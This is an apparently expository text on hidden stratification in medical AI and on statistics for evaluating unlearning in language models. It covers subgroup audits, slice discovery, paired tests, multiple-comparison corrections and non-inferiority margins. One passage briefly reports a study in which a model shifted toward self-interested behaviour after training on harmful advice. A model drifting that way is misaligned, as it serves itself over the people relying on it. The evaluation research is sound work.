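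Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute hidden stratification to four causes: rare subclasses, inaccurate labels, subtle visual features and misleading correlations. They tested rarity and labelling in a controlled experiment on the CIFAR-100 photographs. They trained a network to recognise only the 20 broad groups, then measured its accuracy on each of the 100 classes within them. In some groups, the worst class scored more than 30 points below the group as a whole. Shuffling the class labels within each group reduced the variation between classes by an average of 66%, so chance does not explain most of the variation.

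They then removed three quarters of the dolphin photographs from the training set. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. Doing the same with mountains lowered accuracy on mountains by 19 points and on their group by 5. In another test, the researchers kept all the photographs but mislabeled a quarter of the mountains, which lowered accuracy on mountains by 17 points. Mislabeling a quarter of the dolphins lowered accuracy on dolphins by only 5 points.

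The clinical cases do not fully isolate the other two causes, misleading correlations and subtle features. Chest drains accompany a pneumothorax but are not a sign of the disease, so relying on them is misleading. But cases without a drain are also rarer, and a small untreated pneumothorax is hard even for radiologists to see. Degenerative joint disease is subtle, but 40% of such cases were also labelled normal in MURA. Only the experiments on photographs changed one factor at a time, so the evidence is strongest for rarity and bad labels.

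Rarity does not always cause poor performance. Metal implants were the rarest of the three kinds of abnormality labelled in MURA, at 11%, and the network detected them best. Metal is brighter than anything else on an x-ray. The size of a gap is also a poor guide to its importance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the MURA gap unlikely to matter to patients, because degenerative joint disease is seldom urgent or unexpected.

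### Schema completion, error auditing and clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find hidden groups, all of which apply to the test set and leave the training data alone.

In schema completion, experts list the subclasses that matter before looking at the model's results, then label every test case accordingly. For hip fractures, this meant recording the location and severity of each break. Professional bodies could agree on such lists, which would make different models comparable. Labeling every case for every attribute takes expert time. If experts leave out an important group, its failures stay hidden, and new diseases or treatments can make a list out of date.

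In error auditing, an auditor looks for features that are more common among the model's failures than among its correct answers, as the radiologist did with missing drains. The team then labels only the suspicious groups and measures performance on them. This takes less work than labelling everything, and it can reveal groups nobody had thought of. But the auditor has to notice the pattern, and rare groups are especially easy to overlook. If a test set contains three cases of some dangerous disease and the model misses all of them, the auditor sees three unrelated-looking errors among dozens or hundreds.

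In algorithmic measurement, a program proposes the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the vector that the network computes for each image just before its final output and applied k-means clustering, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of compact clusters. They did this separately for each diagnosis, with two to five clusters. For each number of clusters, they kept the two whose error rates differed most, ignoring any with 100 images or fewer. They then chose the pair whose centres were furthest apart.

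The next table shows how often known subgroups appeared in the chosen clusters.

| Subgroup | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with a drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Bears, among carnivores | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| Forests, among outdoor scenes | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| Lamps, among household objects | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| Metal implants, among abnormal limbs | 29% | 26% | 11% |
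| Degenerative disease, among abnormal limbs | 12% | 8% | 43% |

Clustering worked well at separating x-rays with drains from those without, and it partly separated the three classes of photographs. It failed on MURA, where the two clusters had similar shares of both subgroups. Most cases of degenerative disease apparently fell into clusters the procedure did not select.

Clustering takes little compute, but a clinician still has to work out what the members of each cluster have in common. Clustering can find only groups that the network's representations separate. The method also discards clusters below a minimum size. The hip set contained 81 cervical fractures and 38 subtle ones, so neither group could have formed a cluster large enough to keep. The researchers tested the method on subgroups they already knew about, and recognizing those is easier than interpreting an unfamiliar cluster.

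### Patients whom a model wrongly calls healthy

Researchers can sometimes use hospital records to define patient subgroups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, used patients' recorded age, sex, race and insurance type to check whether errors differed between groups. They trained networks on three public collections, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. For each collection, they trained five copies with different random seeds and averaged the results.

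They focused on the label "no finding", which means that an x-ray shows none of the listed diseases. The underdiagnosis rate for a group s is

P(model outputs "no finding" | patient is in s and has a disease)

Such an error could send a sick patient to the back of the queue. The average AUC over all labels was between 0.805 and 0.859, close to the best published results. On MIMIC-CXR, however, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher for people in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for instance, had a higher rate than white women.

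The researchers also measured the opposite error, overdiagnosis, in which the network finds disease in a healthy patient. Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. Lower accuracy alone should have made both errors more common in those groups, so the network was biased toward calling these patients healthy.

Some of this pattern could come from differences in how common disease is, because the network used the same threshold for everyone and far fewer of the youngest patients were ill. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young patients and 600 of 1,000 old patients are ill. A network misses 60 of the ill young patients (30%) and 120 of the ill old ones (20%), so underdiagnosis is worse among the young. If it also correctly clears 720 healthy young patients and 320 healthy old ones, then 60 of the 780 young patients it clears are ill (8%), compared with 120 of 440 old ones (27%), so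 a "no finding" result is more reliable for the young. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues saw this reversal in their data, where the share of cleared patients who were ill was lower for women than for men and lower for younger patients than for older ones. They argue that underdiagnosis matters more when a model is used to decide who sees a doctor first.

The results differed on ChestX-ray14, where men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. That test set contained only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, and the hospital that supplied it admits only patients with illnesses under study there. Race and insurance data were available only in MIMIC-CXR, and only for patients who had been in intensive care. Software extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports, so the labels may also repeat the radiologists' mistakes or add errors that are more common for some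 groups.

Setting a different threshold for each group could equalise underdiagnosis, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several drawbacks. The hospital would need to know each patient's group, thresholds for small groups would be unreliable, and overdiagnosis could become more unequal.

Newer models can have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model trained on images and text. On MIMIC-CXR, the model's underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

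A gap between demographic groups may also come from another characteristic that overlaps with them. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) examined several characteristics of mammograms together. Architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, made the model more likely to miss an abnormality, even after the researchers adjusted for age, race and breast density. Testing only demographic groups would not have revealed this main weakness. Race and density had no significant association with missed abnormalities, although density did affect false alarms.

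Some models do well on every group tested. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, a study hosted on the website of the medical AI company Harrison.ai, evaluated a pneumothorax detector and found an AUC of 0.981 for simple cases and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the most dangerous kind. The detector's performance in every subgroup was statistically non-inferior to its overall performance. The failure in ChestX-ray14 is therefore avoidable. But the study counted only AUC differences above 0.05 as clinically significant. A drop from 0.981 to 0.931 would fall within that limit, yet it would more than triple the chance of ranking a healthy patient above a sick one.

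### The medical algorithmic audit

A later audit of a hip-fracture detector found a failure that a list of fracture types would not have included. The audit compared the detector with radiologists, tested it on patients from another hospital and reviewed its errors (Oakden-Rayner, 2022, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*).

On average, the detector outperformed the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.988 to 0.999) compared with their combined AUC of 0.969. But when the auditors read through its errors, they saw a surprising number of hips with abnormal bones or joints, including cases of Paget's disease, which disrupts bone renewal. They then labelled every such hip in the test data and found that the detector was wrong on half of them, compared with 2.5% of all cases.

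The group must also have made up less than 5% of the cases, because a group that size with a 50% error rate would account for all of the detector's errors. At 1% of the cases, it would add only half a point to the overall error rate.

The test at the other hospital also showed that the detector's threshold no longer gave the same balance between missed fractures and false alarms. This can happen even when the AUC is excellent, because AUC does not depend on any particular threshold.

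Xiaoxuan Liu, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues set out the general procedure in *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*. They adapted it from Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues' framework for auditing AI inside companies. The procedure has five stages, and both developers and hospitals can carry it out.

Scoping defines what the system is for and how it should help. The hip detector was meant to find fractures of the upper thigh bone, and its intended benefits included faster hospital admission and fewer unnecessary scans.

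During mapping, the auditors trace how data reach the system, what clinicians do with its output and where errors could cause harm. They list possible failures and rank them by severity, likelihood and, where useful, how easily staff would notice them. In the hip audit, the auditors scored severity and likelihood from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a likelihood of 4 meant several times a day. They left out ease of detection because staff would have had difficulty noticing most of the failures. Auditors use the ranking to decide what to investigate first, but Liu and colleagues warn against using it as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for acceptable risk.

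During artifact collection, auditors gather the test data, descriptions of the training data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, the model itself. They may not need the model's code, since they can learn most of what they need by submitting new cases and recording the outputs. A description of the training data alone can suggest weak points, such as a patient group with few examples.

In the testing stage, auditors read the errors and then measure performance in three kinds of subgroup. They begin with the characteristics that medical papers usually list in their first table, such as age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease. These labels normally exist already, so the analysis takes little extra work. The auditors then test groups that clinicians consider risky for the task, such as patients with chest drains. These groups often need new labels, and the auditors use the earlier ranking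 to help decide which ones are worth labelling. Finally, they label and test any group that they discovered while reading the errors, as they did with abnormal hips.

The procedure therefore combines schema completion with error auditing, with clustering as an optional aid. Liu and colleagues treat the subgroup results as leads to confirm in a larger sample, because testing many small groups produces false alarms. They also suggest adversarial tests, in which auditors deliberately change the input. In one such test, other researchers found that the left and right markers on chest x-rays could mislead a COVID-19 detector.

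The last stage, reflection, deals with what to do about the findings. A developer can retrain the model with more examples from the affected group, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital can add human checks, stop using the system for some patients or withdraw it. The hip auditors recommended monitoring cases with deformed bones and excluding them if further evidence confirmed the failure. However, exclusion may leave one group of patients with worse care than everyone else. Liu and colleagues also recommend agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance below which the hospital stops using the system immediately.

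The hip audit shows that this procedure can find a serious failure in a very accurate model, but not how often auditors would miss one. The ranking of risks is subjective, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the engineering method behind it has problems with reproducibility and completeness. Some of the researchers who designed the procedure also produced the published example.

### Slice discovery since 2020

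Researchers now usually call algorithmic measurement "slice discovery", where a slice is a group of cases with something in common. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) combined slice discovery with a repair. Its method trains a classifier on broad labels, clusters the classifier's internal representations within each class, and then retrains the classifier to do well on the cluster where it performs worst. Domino (Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022) clusters images using a model trained on both images and text, so it can also suggest a description of each slice in words.

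Clusters can still be hard for clinicians to interpret. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes CAPRA, a method that builds groups from named attributes, such as age, sex or image quality. It is designed to audit a model when the records that would define these groups are missing.

CAPRA first trains a classifier to predict each attribute from the image. It then corrects the predictions using a small set of patients whose attributes are known. The corrected probability that an image belongs to a group is

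q = (1 − λ)p + λc

where p is the classifier's own probability after a standard adjustment for overconfidence. The term c is the probability of the group, estimated from known patients who received the same prediction, and λ sets the balance between the two. The method then measures the diagnostic model's errors in each predicted group, leaving out very small ones. It gives the most weight to attributes that it can predict reliably and that go with large differences in performance.

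Li and colleagues tested CAPRA on retinal photographs (BRSET), skin lesions (HAM10000) and chest x-rays (CheXpert). They compared it with ExMap, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced a model's decision, and with clusters based on the images alone. "Match" is the percentage agreement with the real attribute most closely tied to failure, and "gap" is the difference in performance between groups, in percentage points.

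| Source of groups | BRSET match | BRSET gap | HAM10000 match | HAM10000 gap | CheXpert match | CheXpert gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 100.0 | 4.9 | 100.0 | 33.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Images alone | 37.6 | 38.6 | 29.1 | 51.0 | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| ExMap | 37.4 | 36.3 | 27.8 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 63.1 |
| CAPRA | 83.3 | 19.0 | 81.7 | 10.8 | 70.5 | 22.5 |

CAPRA's groups matched the real groups much better than the alternatives did on the retinal and skin images. On chest x-rays, they matched slightly less well than groups based on the images alone and about 14 points less well than ExMap's. Li and colleagues count a smaller gap as a better result, but for an audit the best result would be the gap that the real records show. By that standard, CAPRA came closest on the retinal photographs and chest x-rays, although its gaps were more than three times the real ones. On skin lesions it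 was furthest from the real gap, showing 10.8 points instead of 33.4, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed two thirds of the gap.

Li and colleagues combined CAPRA with five training methods on each of the three datasets, and accuracy on the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations. On the retinal photographs, most of the benefit came from having complete records for only 2% to 5% of patients. But because people choose the attributes beforehand, CAPRA, like schema completion, cannot reveal a group defined by an attribute nobody listed.

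Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, use neither records nor the model's representations. They point out that training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners, so clusters of its representations may not show this variation even when it causes errors.

Their method splits each image into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies correspond to broad shapes and high frequencies to fine detail and noise. It averages the strength of the signal at each frequency to produce a profile of the image, and defines the distance between two profiles as

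d = 1 − correlation

Images with similarly shaped profiles are therefore close together, even if one profile has a stronger signal throughout. A clustering algorithm groups the profiles, and the researchers compute the diagnostic model's AUC in each group. They put clusters with fewer than 10 images into a single group of outliers.

Halimi and colleagues trained networks on CheXpert to detect three conditions and tested them on x-rays from three other sources. To check that the clusters were meaningful, they compared them with random groups of the same sizes and with the same proportions of sick patients. AUC varied more between the clusters than between the random groups, sometimes almost twice as much.

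A conventional subgroup analysis by age, sex or the direction of the x-ray would have missed a failure in detecting pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in the ChestX-ray14 images. The AUC was between 0.824 and 0.863 for every group defined in these ways, but 0.645 for the worst group that the spectral method found.

That score matches the one for the group of outliers. These images have unusual profiles, but not necessarily the same unusual profile, so an auditor may not be able to say what is wrong with them. The example is one of the largest drops among nine combinations of condition and source. In seven of the nine, the outliers had a lower AUC than the full test set, and in the other two they had a higher one. The average change was a drop of 0.086. On images from CheXpert, which the networks were trained on, the outliers did not stand out. The method looks useful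 for flagging x-rays on which a network may be unreliable, but less useful for explaining why.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Reporting guidelines have begun to include these methods. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for reports of clinical trials of AI, researchers should describe any analysis of the system's errors or justify not having done one. SPIRIT-AI, the companion guideline for trial plans, has a similar requirement. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups. An error analysis can reveal groups that the researchers did not include in a subgroup table.

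The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on premarket approval, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues quote, calls for a device's labelling to include any differences related to gender, race or ethnicity. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) describes evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for FDA approval and adds that test sets must contain the information needed to identify those subsets. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers of AI devices report performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race, disease severity and clinical site.

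Public documents seldom report results for subgroups. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's summaries for 130 AI devices and found that only 17 mentioned considering performance in demographic subgroups. In 2024, Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the summaries for 692 devices and found that only 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. Companies may have given the FDA more detail privately, but hospitals and patients cannot check it.

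## Statistical tests for small strata

Dividing a test set into strata can expose a narrow loss, but each score is then based on fewer questions. A model's overall MMLU score comes from 14,042 questions, while its computer-security score comes from only 100. Chance affects the smaller set's score much more, so the score can fall when the model's ability hasn't changed, or hold steady after a real loss.

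### Error bars on two falls

The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for accuracy p on n questions:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Li and colleagues reported that CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's computer-security score from 63% to 50%. With 100 questions, the scores have standard errors of 4.8 and 5.0 points, and their difference has a standard error of 7.0. The 13-point fall is therefore about 1.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time, so the p-value is just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 26.6.

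On the 166 virology questions, the score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. This 29.5-point drop is about 5.8 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 20 to 39 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

These intervals rely on an approximation that is poor in small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small test sets and found that nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate. The hip-fracture detector that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied had 90% sensitivity on 38 subtle fractures. The Wilson interval for that result runs from about 76% to 96%, so the whole interval is below the overall sensitivity of 98.1%. For the 29 fractures just below the hip joint's bony prominences, where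 sensitivity was 95.7%, it runs from about 82% to 99%, so the data can't show whether the detector is worse on them.

### Comparing answers question by question

Zephyr-7B answered the same questions before and after CUT, so the two runs were not independent. A hard question is likely to be hard for both versions of the model, and comparing their answers to each question removes this shared variation. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, does this by counting only the questions on which the two runs disagree. Let b be the number that the model got right before and wrong after, and c the number it got wrong before and right after. If accuracy has not really changed, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The size of the change in standard errors is then about

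(b − c) / √(b + c)

The next table shows three invented ways in which a model could have fallen from 63 correct answers to 50.

| Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 7 | 2.5 | 1.9% |
| 32 | 19 | 1.8 | 9% |

The two rows have identical accuracies, but the evidence for a loss is strong in the top row and weak in the bottom one. Published accuracies therefore aren't enough to run the test. Based on them alone, the computer-security result could be from 1.4 to 3.6 standard errors, and the virology result from 4.4 to 7.0. The virology loss is clear throughout its range, but determining whether the computer-security loss is also clear would require the answers to individual questions.

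Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that if two models each score about 50% and disagree on 10% of the questions, treating the runs as independent instead of pairing them by question makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. With a paired test on 25,282 questions, they detected a fall of 0.79 points in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that did part of its arithmetic at lower precision. They also found that running the unchanged model again, or on different hardware, changed whether 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers were correct. The gain from pairing is probably smaller for a heavily damaged model, which disagrees with the original more often.

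To run paired tests, evaluators need to save each answer with an identifier for its question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) could not use McNemar's test because its results on individual questions were not linked across conditions. *evalci* (2026) describes an open library that reads the output of standard testing tools and runs paired tests.

Questions can also depend on each other. RippleBench, for example, has five questions from each Wikipedia article, and a model that has lost knowledge of the topic may fail all five. In that case, 500 questions from 100 articles provide little more information than 100 independent questions. Miller's correction for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

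### Testing 57 subjects at once

Suppose an evaluator tests each of MMLU's 57 subjects for a loss and reports one wherever the p-value is below 0.05. If unlearning has changed nothing, about 57 × 0.05 = 2.85 subjects will look damaged on average. If the test results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 95%.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared compressed models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory, with the originals. In the newer of its two collections, 19 of 309 comparisons had p-values below 5%, while chance alone would give about 15.

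Holm's correction keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5%/57, the next with 5%/56, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the subjects before that point count as damaged. Virology counts as damaged, since its p-value is below one in a hundred million. Computer security would not, even with the p-value of 0.4% in the top row of the table, because the threshold for the second-smallest p-value is 0.09%.

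The false-discovery-rate correction of Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported subjects. The evaluator finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 5%/57, then reports the subjects with the k smallest p-values. Computer security, at 0.4%, would be reported if at least five other subjects had p-values as low. This correction suits a search for subjects to examine further, while Holm's is better for a firm claim about one of them.

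Kübler and colleagues propose another test for damage confined to one task. It finds the task with the strongest evidence of a loss, then simulates a coin toss for every disagreement between the original and modified models to estimate how often chance alone would produce evidence that strong in any task. For one compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, and the p-value was 21% when all questions were pooled but 1.4% with this test. The result is suggestive at most, because they tested 17 model variants.

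### Planned strata and star signs

An evaluator who tests fewer strata can use a less strict correction for multiple tests, provided they choose the strata before seeing the results. If the plan covers only the four MMLU subjects closest to the removed material, Holm's thresholds are 1.25%, 1.67%, 2.5% and 5%. A p-value of 0.4% for computer security would then pass.

A well-known warning against choosing subgroups after seeing the results comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, describes how the researchers divided the patients by astrological sign and combined the signs with the least promising results.

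| Star sign | Deaths within a month, aspirin | Deaths within a month, no aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All others | 654 | 869 |
| Everyone | 804 | 1,016 |

In one trial, aspirin reduced deaths by 23% overall but seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini. The researchers knew the star-sign result was absurd and published it to show how easily chance can produce such findings. The same error is harder to recognise when the subgroup is plausible. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* recounts that a 1978 trial of 585 patients, only 179 of them women, suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had suffered a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The FDA approved aspirin for this purpose only in men until 1998.

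Peto would give some weight to a single planned subgroup if the direction of its effect was predicted, and otherwise assume that the overall proportional effect applies to everyone. That default would be a mistake in unlearning, because both theory and experiments predict extra damage near the removed topic. Virology is therefore a reasonable planned stratum when hazardous biology is removed. No extra damage is predicted for world religions, so a loss there would be an exploratory finding that needs to be confirmed with new questions.

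A significant loss in one stratum also does not show that the stratum lost more than the others. In *Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding*, people aged 85 and over had 14 strokes with aspirin and 24 with placebo, a nominally significant benefit. The researchers discounted it because the numbers were small and a test for differences between age groups gave a p-value of 0.15. An evaluator can make the same check by testing whether scores fell more on one subject than on the rest of the test.

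### Why the worst score looks too bad

The lowest of many noisy scores is usually low partly by chance. Suppose a test has 57 subjects with 100 questions each, true accuracy is unchanged in every subject, and the original and modified models disagree on 14% of the questions. The standard error of each subject's change is √(0.14/100), or 3.7 points. The largest drop among the 57 subjects will average about 2.3 standard errors, so the evaluator should expect one subject to show a loss of 8 to 9 points.

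*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in simulated drug trials. The drug worked in most patients but had no effect in one of 25 overlapping subgroups. The subgroup with the smallest estimated benefit was the one with no effect only 51% of the time, and its 95% interval contained its true effect only 81% of the time.

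Shrinkage reduces the exaggeration by moving each estimate toward the overall result, and it moves the noisiest estimates furthest. In its simplest form,

adjusted change = overall change + B × (stratum's change − overall change)

where B = τ²/(τ² + SE²), and τ is the standard deviation of the true changes across strata. If τ is 5 points, Zephyr-7B's estimated loss in computer security shrinks from 13 points to 5.4, using the independent standard errors. Its loss in virology shrinks from 29.5 points to 15.3.

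Shrinkage can understate real losses. It halves the virology loss, which is almost certainly real. In the drug simulations, shrinkage identified the right subgroup 63% to 67% of the time, and its intervals for the worst-looking subgroup contained the true value 89% to 93% of the time. But for the subgroup in which the drug really failed, coverage fell from 95% to between 73% and 93%. Wolbers and colleagues allow analysts to exempt subgroups that they have strong reasons to expect to differ. Evaluators of unlearning could exempt the near neighbours and shrink only the estimates for other subjects.

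Similar methods exist for AI evaluation. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that pooling information across groups gives reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 cases. *SureMap* (2024) explains that pooled estimates are usually biased but vary much less than unpooled ones.

A fresh sample avoids the bias without assuming anything about the other strata. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether further training had altered models' behaviour. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not move, but two of the seven shifted clearly. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from these questions. The shift toward self-interested behaviour after training on harmful advice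 appeared again.

Prompts found by searching for failures need to be retested. Suppose a model gives gibberish 1% of the time, at random, and a search tries 10,000 harmless prompts once each. The search will collect about 100 prompts, all of which failed, but only about one will fail again if the evaluator reruns them. Retesting therefore separates chance failures from persistent ones. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the evaluator can test reworded versions instead. Neither check measures how common failures are, which requires a new sample of prompts.

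### Why "no significant drop" does not show preservation

Zephyr-7B's drop in computer security was not significant by the independent calculation. A developer could therefore truthfully report "no significant drop" even though the measured loss was 13 points and the interval extends to a loss of 26. A smaller test would make that claim even easier to support.

Two models can also have equal scores but answer different questions correctly. In one of Singh's comparisons, a compressed model and its original had the same accuracy on an MMLU subject with 198 questions. The compressed model had lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others. This was an extreme case, but 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical accuracy had some offsetting changes.

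A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer first states the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, and then has to show that the true loss is smaller. At the usual 5% level, the stratum passes if

measured loss + 1.645 × SE < margin

For computer security, the left side is 13 + 11.4 = 24.4 points, so the result would pass only with a margin above 24.4 points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends reporting the smallest margin the data support instead of a pass or fail. An equivalence test is the two-sided version, which also checks that any gain is within the margin.

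Whether a difference is statistically significant and whether it is small enough to ignore are separate questions. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but all were under 5 points, well within its 10-point equivalence margin. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested whether a language model's treatment of different groups of founders had changed over a year. In its analysis by name, none of the nine comparisons was significant after Holm's correction. The data ruled out a change of 0.2 standard deviations for five of them and were inconclusive for the other four.

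Developers must set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick a margin that the results satisfy. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) shows one way to derive it. The researchers had measured an improvement of 0.18 on a quality scale with a range of 4 points. They converted this to 4.5 percentage points of accuracy and registered that margin before the experiment. Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence, and none stated a margin in advance.

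### How many questions a 5-point margin needs

If the models disagree on a share p_d of the questions, and the true loss is δ, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

n = p_d × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (margin − δ)]²

The table uses a margin of 5 points. The disagreement rates in the top three rows are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile that Singh found for compressed models on MMLU. The last row treats the two runs as independent, with accuracy near 50%.

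| Disagreement rate | Questions needed, no true loss | Questions needed, true loss of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | 230 | 639 |
| 14.0% | 347 | 962 |
| 25.9% | 641 | 1,780 |
| Independent runs | 1,237 | 3,435 |

Neither virology nor computer security has enough questions for any row of the table. At the median disagreement rate and with no true loss, virology's 166 questions are enough for a margin of 7.2 points, and computer security's 100 are enough for a margin of 9.3. Unlearned models may disagree with their originals more than compressed models do, so evaluators should measure the disagreement rate on a trial sample.

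Singh also applies this formula to two-sided equivalence, where it gives only about a 60% chance of passing. The median case needs 480 questions to reach 80%.

Requiring every stratum to pass again increases the number of questions needed. If an undamaged model has an independent 80% chance of passing each of ten strata, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 750 questions per stratum at the median disagreement rate.

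A test of this size can still be useful. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested whether systems were equivalent to a reference model, using 635 paired results and a 5-point margin fixed beforehand. One system passed, and another failed because it would have needed a 12-point margin.

But 5 points is a round number, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing the margin on a practical requirement. On four-option questions, a 5-point fall means the model no longer knows the answers to about 6.7% of the questions, after correcting for guessing. The margin is also meaningless if the original model scored close to chance. A model that scored 28% could lose everything it knew about the subject and fall by only 3 points.

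### No correct answers in 30

Tests for residual capability often end with a score of zero. The usual standard error is then zero too, which wrongly suggests certainty. Suppose a model can still answer a share p of all possible questions about the removed topic. The chance that it gets none of n randomly chosen questions right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that the result leaves plausible:

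p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The rule of three approximates the highest accuracy a model could plausibly have when it gets every test question wrong. If a model gives no correct answers to 30 open-ended questions, it may still be able to answer up to about 10% of such questions. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 questions without a correct answer.

By this rule, the unlearned model that gave no exact matches on MUSE's 100 Harry Potter questions might still give them on up to 3% of such questions. On LUCID's larger set, it gave exact matches on 1.3% of the questions.

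The questions must be open-ended, because guessing on multiple-choice questions makes a small amount of knowledge hard to detect. On a four-option test, knowing a tenth of the answers raises the expected score only from 25% to 32.5%. An evaluator would need about 230 questions for an 80% chance of ruling out that much knowledge.

The rule also assumes that the questions are a random sample and were not used in the unlearning. It therefore doesn't apply to the 50 forget-set requests in Ko and colleagues' study, because they trained their models until none gave a harmful answer to those requests.

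## A reporting format for capability removal

Evaluators in medicine and in capability removal both work with coarse labels and rare subgroups, and in both fields a narrow failure can do harm far out of proportion to its share of the test. The label "pneumothorax" covered both treated and untreated cases, much as an MMLU score covers both law and virology. The fields also differ, so the clinical methods need some adapting.

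### Where the comparison with medicine fails

If 20% of the collapsed lungs that a hospital x-rays have no chest drain, a detector's overall score on that hospital's patients gives those cases the same 20% weight. The score therefore estimates how often the detector will be right there, even though it hides which patients bear the errors. MMLU's questions are not a sample of what people ask. Virology's share of the exam depends on how many questions its compilers collected, not on how often users ask about viruses. A developer therefore needs usage data to turn a 29.5-point loss in virology into a number of failed requests. If a service answers 10 million questions a day, one in a thousand is about virology, and users' questions are about as hard as the exam's, the loss would mean about 2,950 more wrong answers a day. The developer could get the one-in-a-thousand figure only from its own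 logs.

Radiologists can list nearly all the ways a hip breaks, but such a list would have missed the hip-fracture detector's failures on diseased bone. Nobody can list everything a language model can do, so an expert-written plan will miss much more. Evaluators also need to search for failures the plan doesn't cover.

The largest difference is that some of the loss is deliberate. A hospital never wants a detector to miss fractures, but a developer removing hazardous knowledge wants the model to fail certain questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls this goal capability shaping, which means reducing undesired capabilities without harming desired ones. A low score on a stratum may therefore be a success or a failure, and the worst-stratum score can't be interpreted until someone has listed the strata the model should fail.

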